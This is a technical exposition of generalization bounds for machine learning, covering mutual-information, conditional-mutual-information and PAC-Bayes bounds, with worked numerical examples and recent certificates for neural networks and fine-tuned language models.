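Larger amounts of information were harder to estimate. In a test with 64-dimensional variables, 100,000 pairs and a true mutual information of 128 nats, a generative method estimated about 100 nats when the variables were normal. It estimated only 50 when the researchers rescaled each coordinate to be uniform, which does not change the mutual information. At n = 10,000, an estimate of 50 nats would give a bound of 0.05 instead of the correct 0.08. The digits have 784 pixels and a small neural network has hundreds of thousands of weights, so estimating the information from pairs (S, W) is much harder than any task in the benchmark.

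Estimates of mutual information were accurate when the variables had few dimensions. Foresti and colleagues compressed photographs to 16 numbers each and paired them by class, and a simple nearest-neighbour method came within 0.01 nats of the true mutual information at every level up to 2.3 nats.

### Splitting the data among several models

Splitting one large dataset gives several independent training sets, but each model is then trained on fewer examples. If 60,000 examples are split equally among six models, the result applies to networks trained on 10,000 examples.

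In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six ResNet-18 image classifiers for each choice of training settings, using six random splits of the training set from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs in ten classes. Six runs are far too few to estimate mutual information directly, since ln 6 is only 1.8 nats. They instead bounded the information using a formula based on how far the final weights vary around their average over training sets, and estimated that average from the six networks. The formula applies to weights that have been shifted and blurred with noise, so the bound adds a penalty for how much these changes alter the gap between the loss on training data and on new data. The bound was only a few per cent above the true gap, measured with a capped version of the usual training loss.

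This is the tightest recent measurement for a deep network, but Peng and colleagues report that the penalty makes up most of the bound and the information term nearly vanishes. In their best setting, the shift moves every network's weights almost exactly to a point that does not depend on its training set. The shifted weights then have no generalization error on average, so the penalty is the whole generalization error of the original network. They approximate the penalty with gradients of the population risk, which they estimate on validation data. They consider this their major limitation because it prevents a training procedure from certifying its own result.

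### Coin flips in place of fresh data

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, changed the quantity itself. Draw 2n examples from µ and arrange them in n pairs, called the supersample. Flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two examples goes into the training set. The other one is held out. Train on the n chosen examples to get W. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the information that W carries about the n coin flips for someone who already knows the supersample, averaged over supersamples. For a loss between 0 and 1,

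|average generalization error| ≤ √(2 · CMI / n)

The proof reuses the decoupling lemma. Fix the supersample, and let Δ_i be the loss of W on the second example of pair i minus its loss on the first. The held-out loss minus the training loss is Δ_i if the coin picked the first example for training and −Δ_i if it picked the second. Averaging this difference over pairs, coins and supersamples gives the average generalization error, because the held-out examples are fresh data for W. If the coins were independent of W, each pair's difference would average zero and lie between −1 and 1, so it would be 1-sub-Gaussian, and the average over n pairs would be 1/√n-sub-Gaussian. The lemma therefore gives the bound √(2I/n) for this supersample, where I is the information between W and the coins. Averaging over supersamples gives the theorem, because the square root is concave.

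The mean is zero for every W, so the centring problem in Xu and Raginsky's proof does not arise. More importantly, the missing marginal P_W no longer appears. CMI compares the distribution of the output given one set of coin flips with its distribution across all sets, using the same 2n examples. A researcher who has those examples can sample from the second distribution by flipping the coins again and retraining, without new data.

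CMI is also at most n ln 2 nats, the total entropy of the coins, so it is always finite. At that maximum the bound is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is vacuous. The bound falls below 1 when CMI is less than n/2. CMI is never larger than I(S;W), because W depends on the supersample and the coins only through S. But the constant in the CMI theorem is twice as large, so the CMI bound can be up to twice the bound from I(S;W).

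For the learner that returns its first training example, we can learn at most which member of the first pair went into the training set from W, so CMI is at most ln 2. With n = 100 the bound is √(2 · 0.693/100) = 0.12 for every µ, whereas the bound from I(S;W) was 0.32 for a billion possible values and infinite for continuous data. If the data are fair coin flips, the two examples in the first pair are identical half the time, and W then gives no information about which was used. This lowers the bound to 0.083, which is still worse than the 0.059 from I(S;W).

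Steinke and Zakynthinou describe this as reducing the information content of each example to one bit. They also prove that CMI is at most k · ln(2n) if the output depends on only k of the n training examples. This applies with k = 1 to the threshold learner that returns the smallest training input with label 1, and labels everything 0 if there is none. On the real line, this learner's I(S;W) can be infinite, but its CMI is at most 9.9 nats at n = 10,000, which gives a bound of 0.045.

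CMI can be calculated one pair at a time, just as I(S;W) can be calculated one example at a time. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the average generalization error is at most the average over pairs of √(2 · I(W;U_i)), where U_i is the coin for pair i. We again calculate the information for each supersample and then average over supersamples. For the first-example learner, 99 of the 100 terms are zero and the bound is 0.0118, while the true gap is just under 0.01.

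### From weights to loss differences

CMI alone is not much help for most neural networks. If training is deterministic, nearly every set of coin flips gives different weights, so the weights determine the coins and CMI reaches its maximum. Measuring the information one pair at a time does not help, because the weights also determine each coin.

The proof uses W only through its losses on the supersample, so we can replace the weights with something that carries less information. Harutyunyan and colleagues replaced them with the network's predictions and called the result functional CMI, or f-CMI. For each pair i, it is the information between the coin U_i and the two predictions for the examples in that pair. The bound for a loss between 0 and 1 is

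|average generalization error| ≤ average over pairs and supersamples of √(2 · I(two predictions; U_i))

Both predictions are necessary. An algorithm that memorizes the correct label for every training example and predicts the same fixed label for anything else overfits badly, yet its held-out predictions are constant and carry no information about the coins. An algorithm's training predictions alone can carry too much information, because comparing them with the labels of the supersample may reveal the coins even when there is little overfitting.

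Suppose a threshold learner writes its entire training set into the far decimal places of the threshold. CMI then reaches its maximum, even though the extra digits hardly affect the learner's predictions. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that picks a classifier from a class of VC dimension d, the predictions on the whole supersample carry at most about d · ln(2en/d) nats about the coins. For thresholds and n = 10,000, this is 10.9 nats, which gives a bound of 0.047 whatever those digits contain.

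Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, replaced the predictions in the bound with losses. Given the supersample, the weights determine the predictions and the predictions determine the losses, so by the data processing inequality the information cannot increase at either step. For example, a network might call a difficult photograph a cat when it has trained on it and a dog when it has not, and be wrong both times. Its predictions then reveal the coin, but a loss that only counts errors does not.

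Wang and Mao went further in 2023 and used only the difference Δ_i between the two losses. Suppose a network gets both examples in a pair right when the coin lands heads and both wrong when it lands tails. The losses reveal the coin, but their difference is always zero, so the pair contributes nothing to the gap. The bound still holds because the proof above uses only Δ_i and the coin.

These steps also make the quantity easier to estimate. With ten classes, there are 100 possible pairs of predictions. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, there are only four pairs of losses and three differences: −1, 0 and 1. To estimate the information, a researcher fixes a supersample, flips all n coins, trains the network, and records its predictions on all 2n examples. After 30 or 40 repetitions, they count, for each pair of examples, how often each combination of predictions occurred with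 each of the coin's two values. Every run supplies one observation for every pair of examples, so the number of runs need not grow with n.

Estimating the information by counting introduces a bias, which Harutyunyan and colleagues give as shrinking in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of runs. The bias matters for predictions that flip at random from run to run, because in a small sample the flips will look slightly related to the coin even if they are independent of it. With 30 runs, a pair with one such prediction adds about 0.15 to the average, when it should add 0. Most predictions of a well-trained network are stable, so they cause no bias.

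As with subsets of the training set, Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the smallest subsets, here single pairs, give the tightest bound, which also takes the least computation.

### The experiments of 2021

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested f-CMI on two tasks. In the first, a network with about 200,000 weights learned to distinguish handwritten fours from nines, using between 75 and 4,000 training examples. They fixed the random seed so that training was deterministic, which makes the weight-based bounds infinite or trivial. They trained the network 150 times for each training-set size, 30 times on each of five supersamples. The bound was not vacuous even with 75 examples. Enlarging the network to 3 million weights hardly changed the results.

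In the second task, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a larger image classifier pretrained on other photographs, on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 examples from CIFAR-10. They used one supersample and 40 runs for each size. At every size, the bound was about three times the true gap. With 20,000 examples, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%.

A rough calculation suggests why the ratio is about three. Suppose a network makes no errors on its training examples and is wrong on 5% of new ones. If the same 5% of examples are wrong whenever they are held out, about one pair in ten contains such an example, and in those pairs the predictions reveal the coin completely. Each of these pairs contributes 1.18 and the rest contribute nothing, so the average over all pairs gives a bound of 0.115. If instead every new example has a 5% chance of being wrong in each run, every pair carries a little information, and the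 bound is 0.263. This bound is larger because it takes the square root of each pair's information before averaging, so small amounts in many pairs add more than large amounts in a few. The measured 16% lies between the two cases.

When the training loss is zero, Hellström and Durisi avoid the square root and bound the average population risk by the average information per pair, divided by ln 2.

| Where the 5% of errors fall | Square-root bound | Zero-training-loss bound | True gap |
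|---|---|---|---|
| On the same examples every time | 0.115 | 0.098 | 0.05 |
| At random in each run | 0.263 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

They also derive a bound for networks that do make training errors, which compares the training and population losses through a KL divergence. In some of their experiments it was tighter than the square-root bound.

The 2021 experiments compared the f-CMI bound with a trajectory bound, which adds up information over the steps of training. Negrea and colleagues designed this trajectory bound for a version of gradient descent that adds random noise at every step. After one pass through 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with this method, the gap was about 0.02, the f-CMI bound about 0.1 and the trajectory bound about 0.45. On the handwritten digits, the trajectory bound was better for the first 12 passes through the data and then rose to very high values, while the f-CMI bound followed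 the gap closely after 16 passes.

However, the f-CMI bound was large early in training, when the generalization gap was extremely small. The counting bias may explain part of this, since an undertrained network's predictions change a lot from run to run. But predictions can also carry real information about the training set without causing any overfitting. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that attacks can sometimes use a model's predictions to work out which examples it trained on, even when the model generalizes well.

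A small group could run all of these experiments. The main ones took about 900 training runs, and the reported computing time was two to three days on 16 graphics processors. But no network was trained from scratch on a large dataset, and the largest training set had 20,000 examples.

### Measurements from 2026

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) extends the supersample approach to performance measures that are not averages over all examples. These include multicalibration error, which is measured on the subgroup of the data where a model's predicted probabilities are furthest off, and the average of only the worst losses. The paper's experiments show how much computation estimation takes for a small model and a large one.

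The small model was a logistic regression with eight parameters, trained on flight data, and the researchers added normal noise of known size to the fitted parameters. They fitted the model twice for each sampled pair, once with each member in the training set, and left the other coins unchanged. Given the coin, the noisy parameters then follow one of two normal distributions with the same spread. The information depends only on the distance between their centres, so a one-dimensional integral gives its value without any need to estimate the shape of a distribution. The bound was above the observed gap in every setting, and it fell below the trivial value of 1 for the larger samples.

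The large model was a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of its trained weights. Futami and Fujisawa sampled ten pairs from each supersample, trained seven times with each member of the pair in the training set, and applied a nearest-neighbour estimator to the outcomes. This took up to 140 training runs for ten pairs, whereas the 2021 design covered every pair with 40 runs or fewer. Futami and Fujisawa needed separate runs for each pair because they held the other coins fixed while they varied one.

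Futami and Fujisawa call the result a proxy rather than a bound, because fourteen outcomes per pair are few for a nearest-neighbour method. The estimate can be biased, and an average of biased estimates may fall below the quantity the theorem requires. The proxy was much larger than the observed gap at every sample size, for both measures of performance. They conclude that larger models require information estimators that are more accurate and need less computation.

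The 2026 results for deep networks are either close to the true gap or nearly free of population quantities, but not both. Peng and colleagues came within a few per cent of the true gap by using gradients from validation data. The proxy for the vision transformer needs only the supersample but is far from tight.

### What the supersample still requires

To use CMI, a researcher with 20,000 labelled examples has to divide them into 10,000 pairs and train on one example from each pair. The bound then applies to networks trained on 10,000 examples, although the researcher could have trained on all 20,000.

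The theorem also averages over supersamples, but the researcher has only one. The 2021 CIFAR-10 results use a single supersample for each size, so they don't show how much the bound would vary with another 40,000 images. Even the exact average limits only the average generalization error. Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the average squared error by (3 · CMI + 2)/n, and Markov's inequality turns this into a high-probability bound. With a CMI of 50 nats and n = 10,000, the average error is at most 0.1, but the bound that holds with 95% probability is 0.55.

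The larger difficulty is that every run leaves n examples held out. Harutyunyan and colleagues used these examples to measure the true gap, which they compared with the bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, a network's error rate on 20,000 held-out examples is within 0.01 of its population risk with 95% confidence. This estimate takes one run and applies to the network the researcher has. The f-CMI bound for the same data took 40 runs and was 0.11 above the true gap.

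Reducing the number of training runs makes the estimate more like measuring error on a test set. The bound with loss differences also holds if we ignore the supersample and use the plain mutual information between Δ_i and the coin, because a fair coin that is independent of Δ_i still makes the average difference between test and training loss zero. If the algorithm does not depend on the order of its data, this information is the same for every pair. A single training run then provides n observations for estimating a table with six cells, one for each combination of the three possible differences and the two coin values.

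The network misdiagnoses 2% of its 10,000 training records and 7% of 10,000 fresh ones. If the errors within a pair are independent, the table gives an information of 0.0152 nats per pair and a bound of 0.17. But filling in the table requires counting the 200 training errors and 700 held-out errors, and those counts give the two error rates and the gap between them, 0.05, directly.

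## What can replace the unknown distribution in a computable bound?

A bound is only worth computing if it needs neither a large held-out set, which could be used to measure the gap directly, nor dozens of training runs. The obstacle is the output marginal P_W, which depends on µ. The usual solution is to replace P_W with a reference distribution Q that the practitioner chooses before seeing the training set.

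### The price of a reference distribution

For any training set S and output W,

ln(P_{W|S}(W)/Q(W)) = ln(P_{W|S}(W)/P_W(W)) + ln(P_W(W)/Q(W))

We now average both sides over training sets and outputs. The first term on the right becomes I(S;W), by definition. The second depends only on W, which has distribution P_W across all training sets, so its average is D(P_W‖Q). Hence

average over S of D(P_{W|S}‖Q) = I(S;W) + D(P_W‖Q)

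Banerjee and Montúfar call this the golden formula. A KL divergence is never negative, so every Q gives an upper bound on the mutual information I(S;W). The bound exceeds I(S;W) by D(P_W‖Q), which is zero only when Q equals P_W.

In the majority game, the algorithm guesses the more common face of three coin flips. We can compare a reference that gives each guess probability 1/2 with one that gives heads probability 97.2%, the correct marginal for the coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

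| In nats | Fair coin | 90% heads |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;W) | 0.693 | 0.128 |
| Excess D(P_W‖Q), even reference | 0 | 0.565 |
| Excess D(P_W‖Q), 97.2% reference | 1.109 | 0 |

With the even reference, the total is 0.693 nats for both coins, and the generalization bound is 0.340 whatever the coin. Someone who knew the coin was lopsided could have obtained a bound of 0.146. With the 97.2% reference, D(P_{W|S}‖Q) is much larger when the guess is tails than when it is heads, so its average depends on µ.

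Replacing P_W with a reference distribution Q leaves the average over training sets in place. One way to handle this average is to use an algorithm for which D(P_{W|S}‖Q) has a known upper bound on every training set, as it does for a finite class or the Gibbs algorithm. The choice of Q still matters because, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out, the divergence is infinite if Q rules out an output that the algorithm returns even very rarely.

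### Adding noise to every training step

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, found such a limit for training procedures that add random noise at every step. Step t changes the weights to

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t·g_t + noise

Here η_t is the learning rate, g_t is the gradient on a batch of training examples, and the noise is normal with standard deviation s_t in every coordinate. The gradient's length is at most L, which a programmer can guarantee by shortening any longer gradient to length L.

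The final weights are part of the full sequence W_1, ..., W_T, so they carry no more information about S than the sequence does. By the chain rule, the information in the sequence is the sum over steps of what W_t reveals about S beyond the earlier weights. For each step we can use the golden formula with a reference centred on W_{t−1}, that is, a normal distribution for a step with noise but no gradient. Given the batch, W_t follows a normal distribution with the same spread, centred a distance of at most η_t·L away. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread s_t is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s_t². Averaging over the choice of batch can only reduce it. Therefore

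I(S;W_T) ≤ η_1²L²/(2s_1²) + ... + η_T²L²/(2s_T²)

Every quantity on the right-hand side is known before training starts. Pensia and colleagues prove a slightly smaller limit by comparing entropies. Their result also covers any function of the sequence of weights, such as the average of the last thousand steps. The choice of batch may depend on earlier batches but not on the current weights.

If the noise has standard deviation η_t·L, each step adds at most 0.5 nats. After 10,000 steps the total is at most 5,000 nats, and with n = 50,000 and a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is √(5,000/100,000) = 0.22. Doubling the steps raises it to 0.32, and at 200,000 steps it reaches 1 and is vacuous. These bounds apply only to the average gap. To guarantee a gap of 0.22 with 95% probability, Xu and Raginsky's Theorem 3 would require about 4 million examples.

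The noise is also large because it acts on every coordinate. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector is typically 1,000 times as long as the largest possible gradient step. Reducing the noise loosens the bound. With a tenth of the noise, each step can add as much as 50 nats, and the bound becomes vacuous after 2,000 steps.

A shrinking learning rate slows the growth. In stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a standard form of noisy training, the noise variance often equals the learning rate. If η_t = 1/t and L = 1, step t adds at most 1/(2t) nats, so 10,000 steps add at most 5.1 nats and the bound is 0.007. Another 10,000 steps add at most about 0.35 nats. But by then the learning rate is below 1/10,000, so the weights hardly move.

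### Replacing the largest gradient with measured ones

For a deep network without gradient clipping, L can be very large or infinite. Negrea and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, replace it with quantities measured during training. They set aside a random part of the training set and build the reference from the rest. At each step, they centre the reference where the weights would go if the set-aside examples had the same average gradient as the others. The amount each step adds to the bound then depends on how much the gradients differ, which the paper calls their incoherence, rather than on their size.

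They found it best to set aside a single example. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap is then at most the average of √(D/2), where D is the divergence for the whole run. In the earlier case with 50,000 training examples, suppose each batch has 100 of them. Over 10,000 steps, the example set aside appears in about 20 batches, and only those steps add to D. It accounts for a hundredth of the gradient in those batches, so the centres differ by at most 2η_t·L/100. Each of those steps therefore adds at most 0.0002 nats, for a total of 0.004. The bound is 0.045 instead of 0.22, even if the gradients disagree as much as possible.

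In experiments on several image datasets, the squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared length of the gradient. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Yang and Chaudhari, 2025) compares the resulting bound with an earlier one based on squared gradient lengths. For a network with a 2% error rate on handwritten digits, the new bound was 0.25 and the earlier one was 1.25.

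The bound is still an average over training sets. A practitioner can calculate the incoherence for one run on S, but that value only estimates the bound and could be too low.

*Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) improves the reference distribution in the supersample setting, where coin flips choose one example from each pair for training. Its reference distribution uses the weights so far to infer which examples were chosen. Once the earlier steps have made this clear, later steps give little new information and so add little to the bound. The resulting bounds stay below 1 even when the network overfits severely, whereas a bound that adds a fixed amount at each step grows indefinitely.

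### Noise that exists only in the proof

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent adds no noise, so the theorem of Pensia and colleagues doesn't apply to it. A more recent technique adds noise only in the analysis. The real weights follow the usual algorithm, and the proof uses a second, imaginary sequence of weights that takes the same gradient steps plus noise. The imaginary final weights equal the real ones plus the accumulated noise. The proof bounds the information these noisy weights carry about S and adds a penalty for how much the noise changes the loss. Increasing the noise reduces the information term but tends to increase the penalty.

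Earlier versions fixed the size and shape of the noise before training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the noise at each step depend on the steps before it. The noise could, for example, be larger for weights whose gradients have varied more, as in optimizers such as Adam.

When the noise depends on the training data but the reference does not, their variances can differ, and the bound then includes the KL divergence between the two noise distributions. A 10% mismatch in variance adds only 0.0023 nats per weight, but for a million weights that is over 2,300 nats at every step. The extra term disappears if the reference can reproduce the noise, for example because the noise depends only on public information.

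These bounds cannot be computed from the training set alone because they contain the difference between the batch gradient and the population gradient, which is the average gradient over the unknown distribution µ. Peng and colleagues needed validation data for the same reason.

### When training steps cancel

All of these trajectory bounds add up the effects of individual steps, but later steps can undo what earlier ones did. Yang and Chaudhari show this with a data distribution over two examples, each with probability 1/2. The two inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, so training a linear model on one doesn't change its prediction for the other.

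If both examples appear in the training set, gradient descent fits them both and the generalization error is zero. Gradient descent misses one only if all n draws are the same example, which has probability 2^−(n−1). With labels 1 and −1, a loss of half the squared error, and n = 20, the average generalization error after full training is 2^−21, or about 0.0000005, and in general it shrinks like 2^−n. The sum of the variation in the gradients along the trajectory, which the information bounds use, is 1/(2(n − 1)), or 0.026.

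The sum is too large because it counts every difference between two training runs as permanent. Here, any two training sets that contain both examples lead to the same final model, however different the early steps were. Yang and Chaudhari include this convergence in their formula, which gives the correct rate, but it is an estimate, not a guaranteed upper bound. They also mention 2025 work by Dadi and Cevher, whose bounds for noisy training do not grow with training time.

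### From the average to one training set

PAC-Bayes bounds also use a reference distribution, but they apply to the training set at hand. A standard version for a loss between 0 and 1 says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

average of L_µ(W) ≤ average of L_S(W) + √((D(P_{W|S}‖Q) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

Both averages are over W drawn from P_{W|S}, with S fixed. Every quantity on the right is known.

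| Quantity | Source |
|---|---|
| P_{W|S} | The training procedure, for the S at hand |
| Q | Chosen before seeing S |
| L_S(W) | Measured on the training set |
| n and δ | The size of the training set and the accepted risk of failure |

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality again. For one fixed hypothesis w, let g be the gap between its population risk and its empirical risk. The average of e^(2ng²) over training sets is at most 2√n. Since this holds for every w, it also holds on average when w comes from Q, because Q doesn't depend on S. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^(2ng²) over Q is at most 2√n/δ for all but a fraction δ of training sets. For each of the remaining sets, Donsker–Varadhan with F = 2ng² gives

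average of 2ng² over P_{W|S} ≤ D(P_{W|S}‖Q) + ln(2√n/δ)

The square of the average gap is at most the average of the squared gap, so dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound. The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential, so δ appears only inside a logarithm. The bound holds for all distributions over hypotheses at once, so the practitioner may choose P_{W|S} in any way after seeing S.

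For example, suppose an algorithm averages n = 10,000 normal data points with variance 1 and adds noise of standard deviation 0.01, and the loss is squared error capped at 1. Let Q be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the sample average is 0.5, the divergence is 4.2 nats and the bound on the gap at δ = 0.05 is 0.025. If the sample average is 10, Q was a poor guess, so the divergence is 54 nats and the bound is 0.056, which is looser but still valid.

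The argument that no finite upper limit on I(S;W) can be computed from one training set does not rule this out. It relied on a rare component of µ that makes the mutual information infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds the risk directly, and a component with weight 1 in 10,000 can change a hypothesis's population risk by at most 0.0001. PAC-Bayes fails for a different reason when the learner returns its first training example. If the data are continuous, no Q gives that example a positive probability, so the divergence is infinite although the true gap is 0.01.

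The basic bound covers a model drawn afresh from P_{W|S} for each use. If training is deterministic, P_{W|S} has only one possible output, W, and the bound applies to that model. The divergence is then ln(1/Q(W)), which is finite only if Q gives W positive probability. Practitioners therefore store the weights with few digits.

### References learned from part of the data

A good reference distribution Q is close to the trained model, but it cannot depend on the data used to compute the bound. One solution is to split the training set, learn Q from the first part, and compute the bound on the second. The final model may still use all the data.

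In the noisy-average example, suppose Q is centred on the average of the first 5,000 examples, with variance 0.0002. The divergence is then typically 0.35 nats, whatever the true mean. But only 5,000 examples remain for the bound, which raises it to 0.029. That is much better than the 0.056 from a reference centred far from the true mean, and slightly worse than the 0.025 from a good initial guess.

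Large networks gain more from a reference learned from data, because one chosen without data is usually far from the trained weights. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) reports non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 for networks of four and five layers without learning the reference from data. In earlier work, the bounds for networks of nine or more layers were vacuous unless the reference was learned from data.

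A differentially private algorithm can also choose the reference using the whole training set, because its output reveals little about any one example. Banerjee and Montúfar prove such bounds, with an additional term for the privacy loss.

### What current certificates cover

A risk certificate is a computed upper limit on a model's population risk. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published an influential early one for a neural network in 2017. They trained a network to sort handwritten digits into two groups using 55,000 examples, then searched for a normal distribution over its weights that minimized the PAC-Bayes bound. Yang and Chaudhari list the certificate as an error rate of at most 16.1%, and the actual error rate was 1.8%. The certificate applies to a randomized network that draws new weights for each prediction, not to the network they originally trained.

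*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) certifies image classifiers with up to 4.2 million weights. Its bound compares distributions over data instead of distributions over weights, so it doesn't grow with the size of the network. On the full set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the certificates were at most 10.3% for six networks and 8.8% for the largest of them. Bounds based on the weights exceeded 100% for networks with 100,000 weights or more, but they used a reference distribution centred on zero weights, which makes them a weak baseline.

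For language models, the strongest results come from fine-tuning, because the reference Q can depend on the pretrained model and only the changes made in fine-tuning add to the divergence. Suppose a computer can reconstruct the fine-tuned model from the pretrained one and a k-bit message. If no valid message is the beginning of another, we can choose Q to give the fine-tuned model a probability of at least 2^−k, so the divergence is at most k·ln 2 nats.

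*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to models that decide whether a chatbot's response is safe. The usual fine-tuning method, LoRA, stores a small update for each of the model's weight matrices. On a benchmark with about 300,000 labelled examples, these updates took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Even 0.8 million bits would add about 0.96 to the training error in the PAC-Bayes formula above, and the certificates were vacuous.

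Lamb and colleagues therefore used a much smaller update. Its most compact form, for a model with 8 billion weights, has one adjustable number for each of 32 layers. Each number takes 2 bits, and all of them share one 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. Encoding the message's length raises this to 91 bits, or 63 nats. With 300,000 examples, that adds only 0.011 to the training error. Nearly all of the certificate is then the judge's error on the data, so a slightly longer message is worthwhile if it lowers this error.

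On this benchmark, BeaverTails, the certified error rates ranged from 16.9% to 22.6% for five judges. The compressed judges' test error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of judges with ordinary LoRA. The certificates were also non-vacuous on the smallest benchmark, which has 792 examples. The paper uses a tighter inequality than the square-root formula. At that size, the square-root formula would add 0.21 for the 80-bit update.

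These certificates apply to the compressed judge, for prompts and responses from the same source as the examples. A new chatbot or system prompt requires a new certificate. The pretrained model must be independent of the examples used for the bound, which is difficult for an outsider to check when the examples come from a public benchmark.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives bounds for models that learn from rewards for correct answers to mathematics, programming, general-knowledge and database questions. A language model chooses its words at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The proof draws all the random numbers in advance. This makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, and the usual argument applies to all three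 together.

Researchers first train a teacher model, then train a compact student model to imitate it. The teacher can be as complicated as they like because the bound counts only the bits that describe the student. If the student's update takes 100 bits and there are 10,000 training prompts, the penalty is about 0.064 when they test many answers per prompt, and twice that when they test one.

The certified accuracy was 9–51% above the accuracy of the pretrained models and within 6–11% of the accuracy of the fine-tuned ones. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance, and its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible. The guarantee doesn't cover the teacher, which performs better.

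Comparing many settings on the same data loosens the bound only slightly in both cases. Choosing the best of K fine-tuned models adds about log₂ K bits to the message, so a search over 1,000 models adds about 10 bits.

### Code lengths that depend on the data

Sefidgaran and Zaidi place these bounds within a more general theory of compression. In an earlier version of the theory, a codebook lists hypotheses before anyone sees the data, and an algorithm is compressible at rate R if a list of about e^R entries contains a good substitute for its output. The actual definition encodes m training sets and outputs together, using e^(mR) entries, and allows a small probability of failure. The rate R is the same for every training set, so it must be large enough for complicated outputs as well as simple ones.

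Their variable-size version gives each pair of training set and output its own rate, R_{S,W}. A simple output appears near the beginning of the list and needs a short code, while a complicated one appears later. Suppose an algorithm is compressible in this sense, with substitutes whose squared generalization error is smaller than the original's by at most ε. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

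generalization error ≤ √(4σ²(R_{S,W} + ln(√(2n)/δ))/(2n − 1) + ε)

For example, suppose an algorithm returns a model with a 10-nat code on 80% of training sets and one with a 1,000-nat code on the rest. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, a loss between 0 and 1 and exact codes (ε = 0), the bound is 0.030 when the code is short and 0.22 when it is long. A fixed-size code would have to allow for 1,000 nats in both cases, because the long code is needed on 20% of training sets and the bound may fail on only 5%, so its bound would always be 0.22.

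PAC-Bayes bounds are a special case. If the codebook consists of random draws from Q, a hypothesis with probability q under Q first appears after about 1/q entries, so its code length is about ln(1/q).

To use the theorem, the practitioner has to show that the algorithm is compressible, but compressibility is defined using the unknown joint distribution of S and W. A reference distribution can guarantee compressibility for every µ, and the practitioner can then calculate the rate for the actual training set and output. Substitutes that are only approximately right introduce another difficulty, because the generalization errors that define ε contain population risks, which the practitioner is trying to find out.

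### Verifying stability from one training set

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, bound the average gap without information measures, by checking how much the training data can affect the model. Their software calculates ranges that are certain to contain every weight vector that training could reach if a given number of examples were replaced, so it doesn't have to retrain for every possible change to the data. From these ranges it finds the largest possible change in the loss.

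This gives a guarantee for datasets similar to S, but the average gap depends on all the datasets that µ could produce. They therefore consider the replacement of 1, 2, 3 or more examples and discount each result by a factor e^(−βk), where k is the number of differences from S. Let B be the largest discounted value. With probability at least 1 − δ over the observed training set, the average gap is at most

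B · exp(β·√((n/2)·ln(1/δ)) + nβ²/8)

For β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9, regardless of n. If replacing one example never changes the loss by more than 0.01, even on very different datasets, the bound is 0.039.

The calculation needs only a constant number of training runs, and the software checks its own assumptions. But the ranges must stay finite, and they can be much wider than the true effect of the changes. The experiments go from small artificial problems to training the final classification layer of a large language model. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones with a valid proof. Like the mutual-information bound, however, the guarantee applies to the average over training sets, not to the particular trained model.

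### A held-out set

The simplest option is to keep some examples out of training. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model's error rate on 10,000 held-out examples is within √(ln(2/0.05)/20,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, of its population risk with 95% probability. This holds for the particular model tested, whatever its size and however it was trained. If the researcher fixes 20 models in advance and tests them all, all 20 error rates are within 1.8 points of their population risks with 95% probability.

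Using a held-out set is also the extreme case of learning the reference from part of the data. We can train on every training example, use the finished model as Q, and calculate the PAC-Bayes bound on the held-out examples. The divergence is then zero. The bound gives 0.020, compared with 0.014 from Hoeffding's inequality, because it holds for all models at once, while Hoeffding's inequality only has to hold for one. Zhu and colleagues similarly observe that when the model is chosen without using the data, the compression penalty in their bound disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains.

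Holding out examples hurts training most when labels are scarce. The smallest safety benchmark has 792 examples, so holding out half would leave 396 for training and give a margin of 6.8 points. The 80-bit update can train on all 792, but the square-root formula adds 21 points to its training error. Even with this few examples, the held-out set gives the smaller margin, so whether the PAC-Bayes certificate is worth using depends on how much the extra 396 training examples improve the judge.

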